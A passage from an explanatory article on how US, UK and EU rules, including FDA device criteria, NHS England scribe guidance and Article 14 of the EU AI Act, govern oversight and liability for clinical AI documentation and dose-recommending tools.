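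Some states are trying to protect the control that accountability depends on. KFF reports that a California law taking effect in January 2027 will require health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI tools. A doctor who can overrule a draft but has no time to read it would be unable to exercise that judgment.

### When documentation software is a medical device

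Regulators can require companies to test a product before anyone is hurt, but in the US this depends on whether the product is a medical device. The FDA doesn't oversee all AI in healthcare, and it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and AI era* points out that different frameworks therefore govern the tool and the doctor's use of it.

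Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that stores or displays patient records is generally not a medical device if it doesn't analyze them for diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises professionals can also be exempt if they can independently review the basis for its advice and don't have to rely mainly on it. An agent that copies Mrs. Dunn's dose from her chart would probably not be a device, but one that calculates a dose from her weight and kidney function might be. Both the exemption for advice and the argument for blaming the signer rest on the assumption that a professional who can review the software's reasoning will do so.

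Raj Ratwani, a researcher at MedStar Health who studies how people use technology, told HealthDay that there is "currently no safeguard in place" to vet scribe software at the federal level. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approaches and not impose monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk. Neither outcome would have much effect on documentation tools that aren't devices.

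In its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England says that software that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarize it probably is. Many of the summarizing products can still enter the lowest risk class, where manufacturers assess their own products. NHS England also warns hospitals and practices that they may still be liable for claims arising from a scribe's use, so buying a registered device doesn't transfer the responsibility.

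### The US proposal on testing and transparency

US rules for electronic health records have partly substituted for device regulation. They have required developers to test their designs on doctors and nurses and to supply "model cards", which tell users how an AI tool was built, tested and evaluated. A proposal from the federal health IT office would drop both requirements. HealthDay reported in May 2026 that public comment had closed in February and the proposal was still pending.

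Supporters argue that the rules overburden record companies and reduce competition in a market where, according to a 2022 study, two vendors serve more than 70% of hospitals. Regulators add that few clinicians ever opened the model cards. That is a fair criticism of the cards as a bedside tool for doctors, but hospital buyers, safety researchers and lawyers could also use them without needing to open them often.

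The proposal's effect on usability testing is less clear. Leigh Burchell, an executive at a company that develops health record software, reads the proposal as still requiring companies to test but no longer to report the results. If she is right, a company could know that doctors tend to misread its software's medication list without having to tell the government.

Less disclosure makes it harder to justify blaming the signer, because a doctor can't allow for a weakness she has no way to learn about. The American College of Physicians warned that a lack of clarity could raise liability costs, and the American Hospital Association also objected to losing the cards. According to the AMA, a federal antidiscrimination rule already requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. Without information about how a tool was tested, it is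 hard to know what a reasonable effort would be.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals with control more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under these rules, a hospital that gave Dr. Weiss four minutes per summary would have to explain how she could oversee the system effectively in that time.

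But the duties apply only to high-risk systems, and most documentation tools probably don't qualify. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage of patients but not clinical notes. A tool can also be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. A scribe that only transcribes a consultation would fall outside both categories. An agent that recommends doses would probably count as such a device, while a tool that summarizes a record for the next doctor is harder to classify.

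The duties aren't in force yet either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A European hospital that installs a dose-recommending agent now could therefore use it for nearly two years before Article 14 applied. The Article also doesn't determine who would compensate Mrs. Dunn, which would still depend on national malpractice law and the EU's product liability rules.
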